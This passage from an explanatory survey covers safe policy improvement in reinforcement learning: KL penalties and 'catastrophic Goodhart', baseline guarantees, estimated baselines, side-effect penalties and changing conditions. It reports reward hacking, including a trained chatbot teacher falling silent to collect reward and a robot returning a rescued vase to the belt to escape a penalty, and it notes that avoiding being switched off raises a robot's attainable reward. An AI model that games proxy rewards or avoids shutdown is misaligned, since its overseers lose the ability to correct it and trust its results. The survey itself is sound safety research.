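If true utility is light-tailed, it hardly changes as the KL divergence shrinks, so the policy ends up with an enormous proxy reward but no more true utility than the original model. This result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", although true value does not fall far below the status quo.

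However, the same mathematics applies to harm. If the harm done by the baseline model's answers is heavy-tailed, some policies within any KL limit cause arbitrarily large expected harm. Whether training produces such a policy depends on whether the proxy scores the harmful answers highly. A chi-squared limit keeps the expected harm bounded if the harm has finite variance under the baseline, while a quantilizer requires only a finite average.

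Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, true utility rises without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed. But they think independence fails in practice, and light tails alone don't guarantee this result. In one of their examples, errors occur only in answers of middling quality. The highest scores go to middling answers with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never finds the excellent ones.

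Researchers tested whether real reward models are heavy-tailed by examining two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 chatbot-written texts as well. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

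They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores on the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. For this model, then, there didn't seem to be a way to get a high average reward with a low KL divergence.

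The evidence covers two fairly small models, and the search reached only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues expect some future rewards to have heavy tails, as many real-world quantities do.

A designer can remove the tails by bounding the reward, but this may create a new omission. For example, suppose a trading system's reward is its profit. If that reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, the system has no reason to prefer a loss of that size to a ruinous one.

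## What if the baseline is bad, unknown or shifting?

Suppose a town runs its reservoir by a rule that will make the dam fail after ten years. The reservoir earns 60 a year until then and nothing afterwards, so over thirty years it earns 600. A high-water rule would earn 100 a year but make the dam fail after six years. Its total is also 600, so a method for safe policy improvement may certify it as no worse than the current rule. A low-water rule would earn 50 a year, but the dam would survive and the total would be 1,500.

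Here the status quo leads to disaster, so a guarantee of doing no worse than the status quo is worth very little. A regret bound of 400 would help, because it requires a total of at least 1,100, and only the low-water rule earns that much.

Keeping a mediocre baseline also does harm that a comparison with the baseline doesn't measure. If a hospital keeps a treatment that cures 60 patients in 100 when another would cure 90, 30 of every 100 patients stay ill who could have recovered.

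The town could instead demand an absolute floor. Laroche and colleagues point out that SPIBB needs the baseline policy itself, whereas the tests of Thomas and colleagues need only a level of performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a version of those tests in which the user can change the level every round. The town could set the level at 1,100 without knowing what the best rule would earn.

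But if the floor is above the baseline, the baseline is no longer a safe fallback. If the town has never kept the water low, its records can't show what would happen if it did, and the test will probably return "No Solution Found". The town then carries on with its current rule, which is below the floor. A learner with a regret bound would have to try different water levels, and one trial might break the dam.

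*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a reference policy for comparison, and that policy can be poor, such as a rough heuristic or an old system. The method doesn't keep the final policy close to the reference, so the final policy can be far better. For the same reason, the method doesn't guarantee that each policy it tries will do at least as well as the reference.

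Medicine's version of the baseline guarantee is the *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by less than a chosen margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* stresses that such a trial makes sense only if there is good evidence for the standard treatment. Without it, researchers usually do better to test whether the new treatment is superior. By the same reasoning, the town should have its dam inspected before it adopts the current rule as a baseline.

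### Estimating the baseline from records

A hospital may have records of what its doctors prescribed, but not of how likely they were to choose each drug. Simão and colleagues therefore estimate the baseline by counting. If doctors gave a drug in 30 of 100 similar cases, the estimated probability is 30%. SPIBB then uses the estimate in place of the true baseline.

The proof splits the new policy's gain over the true baseline into two parts. The first is its gain over the estimated baseline, which the usual guarantee covers because the estimated baseline could itself have produced the records. The second is the difference between the estimated baseline and the true one. With N recorded episodes and rewards between −R_max and R_max, the margin grows from ζ to

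ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N ),

and the chance of failure grows from δ to δ + 2δ′.

In the earlier problem with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, setting R_max to 0.1 keeps total returns between −1 and 1. With δ′ = 0.025, the extra margin is 0.79 for 1,000 episodes and falls to 0.1 at about 63,000. Those 63,000 episodes are few compared with the 820 million records that the original SPIBB bound requires for a margin of 0.1. The chance of failure rises from 5% to 10%.

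Only more episodes can shrink the extra term, whatever threshold SPIBB uses. Simão and colleagues say this is unavoidable, because otherwise someone could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and get a guarantee of doing about as well as that policy.

They also tested the method on the simulated helicopter, using a neural network to imitate the baseline. The table shows how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average.

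| Records | Method | True baseline given | Baseline estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | SPIBB | 92.8% | 58.2% |
| 3,000 | Soft-threshold SPIBB | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| 10,000 | SPIBB | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| 10,000 | Soft-threshold SPIBB | 100% | 99.6% |

With 10,000 records, estimating the baseline made little difference. With 3,000, plain SPIBB failed to beat the baseline in about 40% of runs. The estimated baseline itself beat the true one in at most 3.2% of runs, so most of the successes came from improvements that outweighed the errors in the estimate.

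An estimated baseline can cause worse trouble when a strong optimiser has to stay close to it. Developers train a chatbot from a model that largely imitates human writers, and the KL penalty keeps the chatbot close to that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this may not keep it close to the humans. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time and otherwise acts like the person. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005. But a policy identical to the imitator has an infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes that action.

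Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and more weight to simpler ones. One hypothesis is that people will act normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever earns the most reward. As with Cohen and Hutter's altered world-models, no data from before the event can be evidence against it. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives this hypothesis a weight of about 2⁻³⁰. A policy that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 21 nats from the imitator, however long it runs afterwards.

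Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on one, Mixtral. They trained a policy to play a teacher, with a reward for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded, and gave it a KL budget for the whole conversation. The trained teachers used much of the budget early on to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little more. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, so silence was a safe way to get reward. The policy did worse than its baseline even under a fairly tight limit. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model 85% of the time with a budget of 10 nats and 89% with 20.

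Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among those it considers, then with high probability any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the humans. But in 2024 they knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator.

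### How permitted losses add up

If a company compares each new policy only with the one before it, k updates may lower the return by kζ, as with the reference resets described earlier. With a baseline of 60 and a ζ of 2, comparing every policy with the original keeps the return at 58 or more. However, if one update raises the return to 80, the next may lower it to 58 and still pass.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* handles this by setting the floor at the original policy's estimated performance and keeping a list of every policy that has passed. The method always runs the policy on the list that is predicted to do best. The margins no longer accumulate over rounds, but the chances of failure still do. At 5% per round, they sum to 100% after twenty rounds. Allowing only 0.25% per round would keep that sum at 5%, but each test would then need more data.

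Doctors call the gradual version of this problem *biocreep*. A slightly worse treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard, which makes it easier for an even worse one to pass. According to *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials*, one conventional margin requires a new treatment to keep at least half the standard treatment's advantage over a placebo. Suppose the original drug helps 40 more patients in 100 than a placebo. If each successor keeps exactly half the previous drug's advantage, the next three help 20, 10 and 5 more than a placebo.

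*A victim of its own progress*, on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's placebo trials. In the example, every successor would then have to help about 20 more patients than a placebo. When researchers want to shorten a treatment, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids the problem by testing all the shorter durations in a single trial, so none becomes the standard for the next. The risk remains for heart stents and valves. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns that their efficacy may decline if makers test each generation only against the one before.

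It is less clear how much biocreep happens in practice. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were, on average, better than the standard. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated how well the margins used in 174 trials would screen out worse treatments. If 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard, 52% of those that passed would be worse. If half were worse, 36% of those that passed would be. The 2011 result suggests that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Both figures include treatments that are only slightly worse, so they don't show how far standards would fall.

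Poorly run trials increase the risk. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) simulates four trials in a row, with treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original. If every patient takes the assigned treatment, even the first has only a 2% chance of becoming the standard. If 30% of each group switch to the other group's treatment, the groups' results look more alike, and the fourth treatment has a 7% chance of becoming the standard.

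Doctors may reasonably accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or safer. But the margin ζ in safe policy improvement usually reflects only a shortage of data, so a company that loses ζ may get nothing in return.

### Which baseline?

So far, the baseline has been a policy that somebody follows. Research on *side effects*, a system's unintended changes to its surroundings, also uses other baselines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from the reward a penalty that depends on how far the world is from a baseline state. In one of their examples, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall and break unless a robot takes it off. The last two rows of the table add baselines of the kinds discussed earlier.

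| Baseline | The vase under this baseline | Penalty for saving the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Whole, on the belt | Small, since the vase has only moved |
| Doing nothing from the start | Broken | Large, for as long as the vase stays whole |
| Doing nothing for one step | Still on the belt, about to break | Charged once, at the rescue |
| Recorded workers, who let nine vases in ten fall | Usually broken | Usually large |
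| A careful expert | Saved | None |

If the baseline is doing nothing from the start, the robot can collect its reward for rescuing the vase and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. In the simulations, the robot did this with five of the eight versions of the penalty. Using the starting state as the baseline works well here but badly in another example, where the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so with two of the three kinds of penalty the robot took the dish away.

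Comparing with one step of inaction gave good results in both examples, but it can fail elsewhere. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a robot driver judged against this baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem.

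They also discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the one-step baseline, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds that in a chaotic world, doing nothing can lead to many different outcomes, so the baseline has to be a distribution of states.

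Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalize a robot for actions that change how much it could earn on several extra rewards, compared with doing nothing. These extra rewards can be random. Suppose the robot could earn 10 on one extra reward and 6 on another after doing nothing, and 4 and 8 after some action. The changes of 6 and 2 add up to 8, half of the original total of 16, so the penalty is 0.5 times a chosen strength. Gains count as well as losses, partly because a robot that avoids being switched off gains the ability to earn more.

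This approach uses a baseline to pursue low regret. Turner and colleagues expect designers to correct a wrong reward after seeing its effects, and they want regret on the *correct* reward to be low over all the rounds of correction. That is possible only if the robot hasn't destroyed something needed to earn the correct reward. In their small grid worlds, as few as five random rewards could be enough to prevent side effects, but Turner and colleagues prove only that learning converges, not that regret is low. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still describes the method as using a designated baseline action, so somebody has to choose that action well.

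### Changing conditions and many copies

Most certificates assume that the new policy will run in the same conditions that produced the records. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* describes a real case where this assumption failed. On the website of a hotel and entertainment company, one policy's estimated click rate fell from 10% to almost zero within days. A fixed floor is unreliable under such changes, because even the old policy will miss it if clicks fall everywhere, and a policy worse than the old one can pass if they rise everywhere.

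Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, forecast the performance of both policies instead. They use importance sampling to estimate what each policy would have earned in every past episode, then fit a trend to these estimates and extend it into the future. The new policy replaces the old one only if the lower confidence limit of its forecast is above the upper limit of the old policy's. The next table compares this test with one that ignores change, in a simulated recommender system. Both tests aimed for a failure rate of at most 5%.

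| Speed of change | Failures, ignoring change | Failures, forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The test that ignores change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes past returns vary so much that the test rarely reaches the confidence level needed to replace the old policy. When change is slow, past returns look steady, so the test approves policies suited to conditions about to end. Forecasting kept the failure rate close to the target, but it gained less than the simpler test when nothing changed.

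The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policies don't cause the change. A sudden jump breaks the first assumption, and running many copies of one policy may break the second. For example, a shortcut that saves time for one delivery van may jam if ten thousand vans take it, and records from a single van wouldn't show this.

Devices that run copies of the same policy also share its mistakes. Simão and colleagues warn that a bad policy running on many devices could endanger many systems, or even lives. Suppose a certificate is wrong 5% of the time and a company has 10,000 devices. If each device gets its own policy, trained on separate records, about 500 will get a bad one. If they all get the same policy, the average is still 500, but there is a 5% chance that all 10,000 will get a bad one.
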